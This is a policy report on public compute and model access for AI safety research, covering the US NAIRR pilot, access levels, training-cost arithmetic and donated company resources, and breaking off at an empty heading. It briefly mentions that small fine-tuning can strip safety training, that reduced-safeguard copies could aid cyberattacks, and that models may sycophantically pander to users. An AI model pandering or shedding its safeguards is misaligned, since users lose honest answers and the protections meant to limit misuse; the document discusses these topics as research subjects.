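# Public compute and model access as government support for AI safety research

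## What safety research needs in compute and model access

AI safety research studies how AI systems fail or do harm, and how people can prevent it. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers prompt models, retrain them, examine the calculations inside them, or build new ones under controlled conditions. They need processing power (compute), mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, and access to models worth studying. Governments have long supported science through grants, and some have recently begun to give researchers time on public computers and to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. In January 2024, the United States opened a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation. Britain has a comparable group of supercomputers, the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR).

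### Allocations and grants

A university can spend a grant on salaries, students, travel or cloud computing. An allocation is a time-limited award of computing time, model credits or storage, and it includes no money for salaries. Its usual unit is the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme provides infrastructure and does not fund research work, so applicants should already have other funds. Those funds must pay the doctoral student who writes the code, the engineer who adapts it to an unfamiliar machine and the people who grade a model's answers. A group with an allocation but no grant may have nobody to use the machine, while staff supported only by a grant may spend their time shrinking experiments to fit the hardware they own.

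In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a set of slides for prospective applicants, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) list grant-proposal language as a common pitfall and tell applicants to show their arithmetic. One sample request asks for 18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, but the earlier experiments it cites, of 500 to 2,000 GPU-hours, don't add up to that total. A sample they rate excellent starts from a past training run of about 500 GPU-hours, plans 200 such runs and divides the work between two computing centres. A sample request for model credits uses the same kind of calculation. It estimates the monthly traffic of a public data service in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and arrives at $16,000 of OpenAI credit for a year.

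A government that owns a machine can promise a fixed number of GPU-hours and deliver them regardless of changes in rental prices. It can also reserve several hundred linked GPUs for one project at a time. A larger grant can buy GPU-hours too, and Amazon Web Services (2024), in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, offers blocks of up to 512 GPUs for as long as six months, but the market sometimes runs short. SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage*, reported in 2026 that on-demand GPU capacity had sold out, and that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. A university that wrote its budget a year earlier cannot respond to such changes.

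Money helps less with model access than with compute, because most kinds of access have no list price. Anyone can pay to query a commercial model, but only the company can decide who examines the inside of a closed model or tests one before its release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) observes that developers have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it. A government can negotiate for access with advantages a university usually lacks: secure premises, staff with security clearances, expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and the prospect of regulation. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends another approach, an independently mediated access programme, which would presumably take the choice of researchers at least partly out of the companies' hands.

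### Levels of model access

Casper and colleagues borrowed their terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the system. They also described "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. A few months earlier, Bucknall and Trager (2023) had looked at access from the researcher's side in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They examined 66 safety papers, interviewed 12 AI researchers, and divided access into sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background information or related models.

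Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish the depth of access to the model, the information that comes with it and the time allowed. They combine depth and information into three levels for outside evaluators: AL1 (black-box, minimal information), AL2 (grey-box, substantial information) and AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information). They believe these match, in order, the standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Matching white-box access to "more innovative" processes suggests that such access is rare.

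The practical options for a research programme, roughly in order of depth, are API access, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, open weights, the internals of closed models, and pre-release access. An open-weight model gives deeper access than a commercial API, but to a different model. Pre-release access is defined by when researchers get the model, and it can be quite shallow.

API access means using a model over the internet. The researcher sends and receives text but never sees the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. This is enough for much behavioural evaluation, as Bucknall and Trager's interviewees confirmed, although several thousand repeated queries can strain an academic budget. Some APIs also return the probability of each possible next token, which gives a steadier estimate of how often a behaviour would occur than counting sampled answers does.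 Casper and colleagues point out that the space of possible inputs is vast, so a finite number of queries can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. They add that testers cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. Researchers also may not know what they are testing. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had probably had no such training.

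*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, such as through an API, is the minimum any informative audit requires, because outputs are evidence of how the system would behave in practice and the same test works on models of quite different design. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Through an API, the researcher uploads the examples and the company trains the model on its own servers, where the parameters remain. Researchers can then test how the model's behavior has changed, including whether a little new data brings back abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a language model's safety training. However, the company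 still chooses the training method and may screen the data. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or its near equivalent, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access and reserve only custom training objectives for white-box access. Two audits described as having "grey-box access" may therefore have allowed quite different tests.

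A reduced-safeguard version is a copy of a model with some refusals or filters removed. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model could have done the task. With a "helpful-only" copy, which was never trained to refuse, the tester can estimate the ability directly. The depth of access is a poor guide to how much harm could follow from granting it. Charnock and colleagues class the use of such a copy as black-box access, since only text goes in and out, but they also note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack.

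Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A researcher with enough compute can then read the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), calculate gradients (which show how small changes to the parameters or the input would alter the result), disable components, or retrain the model with any objective. Results sometimes carry over to closed models. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from methods that researchers had first run on open models. However, open models may lack the behaviour a researcher wants to study. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of letters that stand for other words. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of 2023 did it badly, so the interviewee saw little point in examining how they did it. Open models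 have improved a great deal since then, and SemiAnalysis reported a sharp rise in the use of two of them, GLM and Kimi K2.5, in 2026. The problem remains for any behaviour that appears first in closed models.

Access to the internals of a closed model would remove that difficulty. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Through an API, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. It is not proof, because the classifier may just be weak, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect.

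Companies fear that this kind of access would leak their models. The fear has some basis, since researchers have worked out a closed model's internal dimensions from token probabilities alone. Casper and colleagues reply that the parameters can stay on the developer's servers. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, an outsider submits arbitrary analyses through a special interface and receives the results. In their comparison, this allows everything that full white-box access does except copying the parameters. Under a related proposal, auditors develop their tests on a mock model, and the company then runs them on the real one. Where neither approach is enough, auditors can work on the company's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. However, Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

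Pre-release access lets outsiders examine a model while its developer can still change it or postpone the launch. In practice it goes to a few government institutes and specialist evaluators. Time is often their tightest constraint. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version rather different from the one the evaluators saw.

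### What different research agendas need

Safety research agendas differ greatly in the model access they need. Bucknall and Trager looked at 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, and found that none relied on an API alone. Fourteen used models built by the researchers' own organisations, nine used open-source models and two used a mixture. Of 15 evaluation papers, five used an API. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started with the publication lists of five AI organisations, then added papers that cited those publications.

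Their four categories (alignment, evaluation, interpretability and robustness) do not include a separate one for learning theory, the mathematical study of what networks learn from data and why. Scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, has no category of its own either. Each field's needs depend on its methods. Theorists mostly prove results or train small networks. Oversight experiments often set one model to judge or question another, and an interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that such setups may need only ordinary sampling from each model, but with more flexibility than an API easily provides.

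| Research agenda | What the work involves | Compute | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning theory | Proofs, and experiments on small networks | Little; often a single GPU | None; researchers train their own networks |
| Behavioural evaluation | Many prompts, with repeats for statistical confidence | Few GPUs, but a budget for API calls | API, to a version that stays fixed |
| Interpretability | Reading and altering intermediate computations | One GPU for small models, one or more eight-GPU machines for large ones | Open weights, or the internals of a closed model |
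| Scalable oversight | Models or people check other models' work, sometimes with training on the verdicts | Moderate to large; several models run together | API for simple designs; fine-tuning or open weights where training is involved |
| Training on altered data | Building models that differ only in what they learned from | Large; about 14,600 GPU-hours for each model of 7 billion parameters | No outside model, but open data and training code |
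| Testing of safeguards | Attacks on refusals and filters, and attempts to strip them out | Small to moderate | Reduced-safeguard version and separate access to filters; open weights for tampering tests |
| Study of unreleased models | Tests of ability and behaviour before launch | Mostly on the company's servers | Pre-release access, at whatever depth the company allows |

The shortage that holds a project back therefore differs from row to row. More GPUs would not help a group that wants to examine a model before launch. A group that trains on altered data needs a model that does not exist yet, so access to all of a company's current models would not solve its main problem.

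### The cost of one training run

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether text about AI in the training data affects how a model later behaves. The test required four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One used ordinary data, one used data with most discussion of AI removed, and two used data with added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

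A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Running the model forwards takes two of them, a multiplication and an addition. The other four go on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Rounding the model up to 7 billion parameters gives:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations

If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's rated peak, the run takes 5.25 × 10⁷ GPU-seconds, or about 14,600 GPU-hours. A standard machine with eight GPUs would need 76 days. A cluster of 512 GPUs would need a little over 28 hours if the work divided perfectly, though in practice it does not quite do so.

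By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the same model on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in all, takes one ten-thousandth as much compute.

| | Training from scratch | Small fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 billion | 50 million |
| Operations | 2.1 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU-hours | about 14,600 | about 1.5 |
| Time on 8 GPUs | 76 days | 11 minutes |
| Cost at $5.97 per GPU-hour | about $87,000 | under $9 |

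The price is what Amazon charged for a reserved H100 in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated 2026). Other sellers charge less. Nebius, a specialist cloud company, raised its on-demand rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable reported in *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At the new rate, the full run would cost about $65,600. One-year contracts were cheaper still, at $2.35 in March according to SemiAnalysis, but renting even eight GPUs for a year at that rate costs about $165,000. Short jobs like the fine-tuning run waste time on loading and setup, and researchers rarely need only one, but even ten times the estimated cost would be less than $90.

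Rising prices can also reduce what a fixed budget buys. An example on Amazon Web Services' *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* page uses a rate of $3.93 per H100 per hour for March 2025, and by August 2026 the listed rate in the same region was $5.19. A grant of $57,400 would have covered the full training run at the March 2025 rate. An allocation of 14,600 GPU-hours would still cover it in October 2026. At that month's price, the grant buys only about two thirds of the run, which is of limited use to an experiment that compares finished models.

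Experiments also usually need more than one training run. *Alignment Pretraining* needed at least three new models for its four-way comparison, or roughly 44,000 GPU-hours by the same estimate. Running them one after another on a single eight-GPU machine would take about seven and a half months, and researchers might discover a mistake in the data only at the end. The same runs would take three and a half days on 512 GPUs.

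For the ordinary-data model, the researchers could reuse one from an earlier project, O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes an open-weight model harder to misuse. That project had drawn on several sources of compute. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the GPUs the team used to develop its filters, and the team ran its experiments in tampering with the finished models on Isambard, a publicly funded British cluster. Another firm, Prime Intellect, gave technical support during the main training runs.

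## The US National AI Research Resource

NAIRR gives US researchers one place to request the mix of donated and public compute that the *Deep Ignorance* team used. Federal agencies, universities and companies offer machines, datasets and model access, and NAIRR acts mostly as a broker, matching these resources with projects that its reviewers approve. Its value to safety research depends on what those partners offer and on the priorities that the National Science Foundation (NSF) sets, and both have changed since the pilot began.

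### From task force to operations centre

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to form a task force to study whether a shared national AI research resource was feasible and to plan how to build and sustain it. According to NSF, Congress asked for twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The task force held eleven public meetings between July 2021 and January 2023. Its final report, released in January 2023, proposed building the resource in phases, with the option of running a pilot while the full version was being built.

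President Joe Biden took up the idea in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot. NSF opened it in January 2024 with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners. NSF described the pilot as a two-year "proof of concept", according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*.

The pilot has run beyond its original two years and continued after President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order. An NSF spokesman said in 2025 that it was still operating, according to a FedScoop article published a year later, *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Trump's AI Action Plan recommended a permanent body to run NAIRR, and in September 2025 NSF invited bids for an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego won, working with the Texas Advanced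 Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, an article dated 1 September on the San Diego centre's website.

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) sets out the terms of the award, which comes to $7 million a year. The money pays for a web portal, user support, training and coordination with the partners, but not for research projects, the computers that researchers use, or competitions to select new resources. The centre must also set up a forum of users with an elected chair and board, which gives researchers at least a formal way to complain. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years. The award makes NAIRR more durable as an organisation, but the supply of compute still depends on NSF's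 other programmes, other agencies and gifts.

### How a project gets an allocation

Applicants write a proposal of at most three pages. Michael and Middelkoop suggest spending a little over a page on the scientific goal, about a page on the estimate of compute and storage, and the rest on the team's experience and the support it needs. A CV and references go in separate files. Everyone who uses the resources must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, but they need not be US citizens unless a particular machine is restricted to citizens.

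Peer review takes place about once a month, with at least two reviewers for each proposal. They use six criteria: fit with the programme's focus areas, readiness and the prospect of near-term progress, technical feasibility, need for NAIRR's resources, the team's experience, and the justification for the amount requested. Scientific importance is not a separate criterion, although Michael and Middelkoop list failure to show scientific merit among the common reasons for rejection. These criteria probably favour a team that has already run a smaller version of its experiment over one with a new and untested idea. The newer Start-Up allocation partly offsets this by letting a team collect the measurements that a full proposal needs. It offers up to three months on a single resource. Applicants submit an online form and an optional one-page document, and hear back within two weeks.

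Proposals that pass review go to a matching committee with representatives of every resource provider, including the companies. The committee may reduce the amount requested or move the project to another machine. A safety team that plans to break a company's safeguards may not want that company to read the plan in advance. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can have their proposals hidden from the non-government partners, but a team that needs the company's own model does not have that option.

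Applicants receive a decision within three months, and getting onto the assigned system takes another one to three weeks. A team that applied in mid-January might therefore not start until early May. The programme had aimed to be quicker in 2024. According to the NAIRR Pilot's July 2024 FAQ, a request submitted by the 15th would typically have a decision by the end of the following month.

Once the work starts, the team has 12 months to use its allocation. It must submit short progress reports and a final report, and share its results openly. The NAIRR Pilot has had this openness rule since its first call, which required all results to be "open and publishable" and referred anyone with commercial plans to the computing centres directly. Most academics would publish anyway, but the rule is harder to apply to research on dangerous capabilities, where a team might find a reliable way to extract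 weapons advice from a model and have good reason to withhold the details.

An ordinary NAIRR award includes no money for the research itself, though NSF has separately supported some "demonstration projects" in which teams try out new uses of NAIRR.

### Three sample requests

Michael and Middelkoop's sample proposals show the rough scale of a NAIRR request. The weak one is for 72,000 GPU-hours on Lonestar6, a machine in Texas for which the slides list 48 A100 GPUs (the model before the H100). The project would occupy all 48 for about two months. Michael and Middelkoop criticize the proposal for its faulty arithmetic and for not explaining how the applicants' earlier experiments resemble the planned ones.

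The sample compute request rated excellent proposes 200 training runs at about 500 hours each on an A100, or 100,000 A100-hours in total. The applicants request 50,000 GPU-hours at Purdue University and 25,000 hours on Intel processors in San Diego. If half of the runs go to each place, they must be assuming that the Intel processors are twice as fast as an A100. They report a twofold speedup for the H100 but give no figure for the Intel chips, so a reviewer could still question the number of Intel hours.

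By the same twofold ratio, 100,000 A100-hours would be about 50,000 H100-hours. Training three new models for an experiment like *Alignment Pretraining* would take about 44,000 H100-hours. A safety project that trains its own 7-billion-parameter models would therefore need about as much compute as a request that NAIRR's trainers present as a good example. In its 2024 answers, the programme set no upper limit on requests, though the committee can still cut them.

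In the third sample, also rated excellent, a public data service expects to send OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 million input tokens a month, at $5 per million, and to receive 75 million output tokens, at $15 per million. The slide gives the monthly cost as $1,335, which is a slip:

50 × $5 + 75 × $15 = $250 + $1,125 = $1,375 a month

Twelve months at the correct rate would cost $16,500, so the $16,000 that the applicants requested would run out about eleven days early. The traffic estimate is a bigger problem than this small shortfall. The service has around a million users a month, each making several queries, but the request allows an average of only 50 input tokens and 75 output tokens per user a month. That is about enough for one short question and a brief answer. Perhaps only a fraction of users would try the new tools, but the applicants don't state this assumption. If every user asked three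 such questions a month, the annual cost would be close to $50,000.

A team could estimate the cost of a safety evaluation the same way. Suppose it sends a model each of 10,000 prompts 20 times, and each exchange averages 250 input and 375 output tokens. The evaluation would use 50 million input and 75 million output tokens, the same as one month of the sample project, and cost $1,375. Running it on a dozen versions of a model would cost $16,500.

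### The place of safety in the calls

When NSF first invited proposals in early 2024, it gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase from the title of Biden's order. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions listed five kinds of research aim:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate, valid and reliable while controlling bias;
- making learned models more interpretable and private;
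- making models less vulnerable to families of adversarial attack, meaning inputs designed to cause failures;
- improving the means of assuring that a model's behaviour fits societal values and obeys safety guarantees.

Reviewers could consider projects in health care, the environment, infrastructure or education "secondarily". The first review criterion was fit with the call's theme, so safety projects had an advantage.

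By September 2025 the programme had six focus areas. Michael and Middelkoop describe the one closest to safety as covering AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust". The other five are automation of science and engineering, research with sensitive data, the combination of AI with simulations, open-source tools and models, and workforce training. None of the six contains the word "safe" or "safety". NSF's four general goals for NAIRR are similar, and list interpretability, security and trust last.

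How much the change affects a research group depends on its subject. Both lists name interpretability, so an interpretability project could use almost the same application in either year. Work on adversarial attacks fits under security. Michael and Middelkoop also give benchmarking existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project. The fifth aim of 2024 has no clear successor. A group working on scalable oversight, or on whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, would now have to describe its work as research on trust. It would probably still be eligible, but would compete on equal terms with a project that uses AI to speed up chemistry.

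Some of those applications were present from the start, however. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) describes the results of the safety-first call. The topics included language model safety and security, privacy, and generating privacy-preserving synthetic data. Other winners planned to map permafrost from satellite images, build a large model for aquatic science and identify agricultural pests. Since projects outside safety also won access when safety had priority, the later loss of that priority may have hurt safety researchers less than the change in wording suggests.

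### The awards

NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first round of 35 projects on 6 May 2024. Of these, 27 received time on NSF-funded computers and eight on Department of Energy systems, including the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said that 50 projects had received positive reviews but that there were not enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. If the 35 were among those 50, about 30% of the positively reviewed projects received no computing time in that round.

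The first round offered only government-supported machines. The next call, which opened on the day of the awards, added access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety researchers in the first group could therefore train, modify and inspect models on public hardware, but the programme gave them no credits for studying the most capable commercial systems.

The programme then grew quickly. NSF counted over 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months. By September 2026 Bruch put the number at about 900 after two and a half years, so more than half had joined in the last year of that period. NSF counted over 800 research projects alone.

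These totals do not separate safety research from other work. The NAIRR website lists each project's leader, institution, title, abstract and resources, so anyone can count the safety projects, but the count depends heavily on how they define safety research. If serving any of the five aims of 2024 is enough, work on the accuracy of a medical model counts, because accuracy and reliability were among those aims. A narrower definition would include only projects that mainly study how AI systems fail or do harm, or how people can prevent it. This would exclude much of the work on accuracy and keep most of the work on attacks, evaluation and alignment.

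The difference matters for one first-round project. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, announced that Chinmay Hegde would use the pilot to improve AI vision models, and said the programme would advance responsible AI research. The project could qualify under the broad rule, since better vision models may well be more reliable. Under the narrow rule, it would depend on whether Hegde's group set out to study failures or mainly to improve performance, which is unclear from the announcement's title. A total for NAIRR's support of safety research would be of little use without a rule for such cases.

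Counting projects would also give very different awards equal weight. The sample requests run from $16,000 of model credits to 75,000 hours on two types of processor. Ten small evaluation projects might use less of the programme's capacity than one project that trains models. A fair measure of support for safety would therefore add up GPU-hours and credits as well as awards, using the amounts the matching committee granted, which may be lower than those requested.

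### Who sets the terms of donated access

NSF's partners decided what to give and, in several cases, what researchers could use it for. The main contributions that bear on safety research, as NSF lists them, are these:

| Partner | Contribution | Purpose or limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for model access | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
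| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits, and access to leading models | Broad, with tools for work on fairness, reliability and privacy |
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on DGX Cloud | Broad |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits | At least 20 research projects |
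| Hugging Face | 100 compute grants | Demonstrations, evaluation and fine-tuning of models |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 hours of GPU access | Training a large model for scientific research |
| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | Subject to the models' licences |
| IBM | Datasets and benchmarks | AI safety and trust evaluation, and models for several sciences |

OpenAI's $1 million is the only model access on the list that a company set aside for safety research. It would pay for about 60 projects the size of the GPT-4o sample, which could make a real difference to behavioural evaluation. It also makes OpenAI the sponsor of research into its own models' faults, although the programme's peer reviewers judge the proposals.

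Anthropic offered its credits only for work related to the climate. A team that wanted to compare how Claude and OpenAI's models respond to dangerous requests could therefore apply for OpenAI credits, but not for Anthropic's. Ten climate researchers may have made good use of Claude, but Anthropic's terms prevented a public programme that put safety first from directing these credits to safety research.

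The companies may have relaxed their conditions since then. The GPT-4o sample from September 2025 does not mention safety, evaluation or societal impact. OpenAI may have widened its offer, or the credits may have come through Microsoft, whose contribution also includes OpenAI models. Either way, applicants depended on terms that companies could change.

Companies can also suspend their donations. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 slides list NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud under the heading "On Pause". The NVIDIA service accounted for $24 million, the largest single item that NSF valued in dollars. Microsoft Azure and the IBM and Voltage Park clouds were still available. The slides give no reason for the pause, but lost revenue may have played a part. NVIDIA's finance chief told investors in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out", so by then companies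 were giving up more revenue for each hour of computing they donated.

The contributions also offer only shallow access, judged by the levels that Casper and colleagues describe. Researchers can query commercial models and use open-weight ones in any way the licences allow. The Allen Institute for AI supplies a large open training dataset, which researchers can use to test the effects of changing the data. None of the contributions provides access to a closed model's internals, to a version with reduced safeguards, or to a model before its release. NSF supports work on the internals of open-weight models through a separate project, the National Deep Inference Fabric. For closed models, NAIRR helps academics pay for queries that any paying customer could make.

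In the Deep Partnership, a recent addition, a company works closely with selected research projects. The project areas, expectations and deadlines vary by partnership. The company could give researchers more than ordinary API access, but it would also have more influence over the research than when it donates credits. Whether the added access or the added influence matters more would depend on the agreement, especially on who decides what the team may publish. NAIRR generally requires open results, which gives researchers a useful starting point for negotiating publication terms.

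### The limits of the hardware

The federally supported part of NAIRR is more dependable than the gifts. Michael and Middelkoop's slides list five systems with H100s or the related Grace Hopper chips:

| System | GPUs of the H100 generation |
|---|---|
| Vista, Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI, University of Illinois | 456 |
| Expanse AI, San Diego | 136 |
| Bridges-2, Pittsburgh | 80 |
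| Anvil AI, Purdue University | 80 |
| Total | 1,360 |

These machines could support much of the safety research that uses open models, and any of the five is large enough for a typical interpretability project. Training the three new models in an experiment like *Alignment Pretraining* would take about four days on all of DeltaAI, or about 23 days on all of Anvil AI, if the work divided perfectly among the GPUs. In practice, researchers share the machine with other projects and have to wait for time on it. Only Vista has enough GPUs for one project to use 512 at once, and that would displace most other users.

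Running continuously for a year, all 1,360 GPUs would deliver about 11.9 million GPU-hours, enough for about 800 training runs of 14,600 GPU-hours each. But NAIRR shares some of the machines with ACCESS, another NSF programme that allocates time on them, and has to divide its own share among hundreds of projects. The older systems on the slides add several hundred A100s and still older chips, which are adequate for small models but slow for large training runs.

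NSF does not expect to catch up with the largest companies. In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, its acting head of computer science and engineering, said there would be capabilities "at the very highest end that NSF will be priced out of". She wanted researchers to have broad access to the level just below that and thought they needed to stay "in shooting distance" of the top, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. Otherwise, she argued, a new idea would have no path from a first test to a large trial.

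Her argument suits some safety questions better than others. Researchers can develop a method for reading a model's activations on a small open model, then apply it to larger ones as they become available. But access to models one level below the most capable does not help with behaviours that appear only in the most capable closed models. Studying those requires a company's permission, which a larger NSF budget would not secure.

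NSF is adding capacity through other programmes in the meantime. In August 2026 it announced State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million programme in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to expand access to compute and data. The operations centre will coordinate with the hubs. The programme's stated aims are scientific discovery and a technical workforce, so safety groups will probably benefit as general users rather than through a reserved share. Georgia Tech has also opened Nexus, a supercomputer built with $20 million from NSF. At least 90 per cent of its capacity will go to researchers around the country through peer review, and it will also support NAIRR, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*.

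### The bill to establish NAIRR in law

NAIRR still has no statute of its own. It began under an executive order that a later president revoked, and it continues because NSF and the Trump administration chose to keep it. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law. According to FedScoop, the act would have NAIRR offer computing, datasets, training tools, "structured access to AI models" and, in a joint project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, testbeds. Structured access generally means use of a model under controlled conditions. A legal mandate to provide it might give NSF more leverage with the companies, though it would not require them to open their models.

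The bill's supporters include safety among its purposes. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate version in April 2026 with another Republican and two Democrats. In *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), his office promised a focus on the "safety, reliability, and trustworthiness" of AI. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised a concern closer to universities' interests, that advanced research might take place only "behind closed doors" at companies large enough to afford the compute. The House Science Committee approved his version 29–0 on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

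By 17 September, neither the NAIRR bill nor any other AI bill that the committee had approved over the summer had gone further, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte thought Congress could combine them into a single bill and vote on it in December. That may help NAIRR by making it part of a larger deal, but it could also tie a bill the committee approved unanimously to the most disputed part of the package, a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build AI models.

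Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and any bill that has not become law lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. In late November Obernolte still hoped for a House vote on the summer's AI legislation before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If the legislation lapses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, which they could do under Democratic leadership with support from both parties. In the meantime the operations centre has its award, though NSF can end it if priorities change or money runs short.

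## The National Deep Inference Fabric

A research group that wins time on a NAIRR machine still has to install a model, spread it over the GPUs and write the code to examine it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does most of this work once for all its users. A team at Northeastern University, led by computer scientist David Bau, keeps large open-weight models loaded on a public supercomputer. Researchers elsewhere send experiments to run on them over the internet, and can read and change the models' internal computations. "Inference" here means running a trained model.

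### The award and the service

Northeastern University (2024) announced on 2 May 2024 that NSF was funding NDIF with $9 million. The agreement runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a third-party copy of the federal award record. Eleni Miltsakaki, NSF's programme director for NDIF, tied it to Biden's executive order and said it would help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure. NSF also expected it to serve medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and the humanities.

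NSF planned to run the service on DeltaAI, a University of Illinois system that also provides computing for NAIRR. NDIF's *The Fabric* now lists Delta, another machine at the same centre, with Nvidia H200 and older A40 GPUs. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, an unofficial June 2026 copy of the project's home page, lists one machine with eight H200s and six with four A40s each. That would make 32 GPUs, compared with 456 in DeltaAI.

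The team hosts Meta's Llama 3.1 in several sizes, up to 405 billion parameters, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1. The June copy marks the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models as "hot" and the two largest models as "warm", so users presumably wait while those two load. Researchers can also request other open models, including copies saved partway through training (checkpoints), which let them study when a behaviour first appears.

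The NSF-funded machines are for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the models more broadly as "open for public use", but the affiliation rule is more specific. Users can start work once they register for a free key, without the proposal and review that NAIRR requires. They also need the developer's permission to use models with restricted downloads. Since October 2025, people who do not write code have been able to run experiments in a browser tool called Workbench.

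### How an experiment runs

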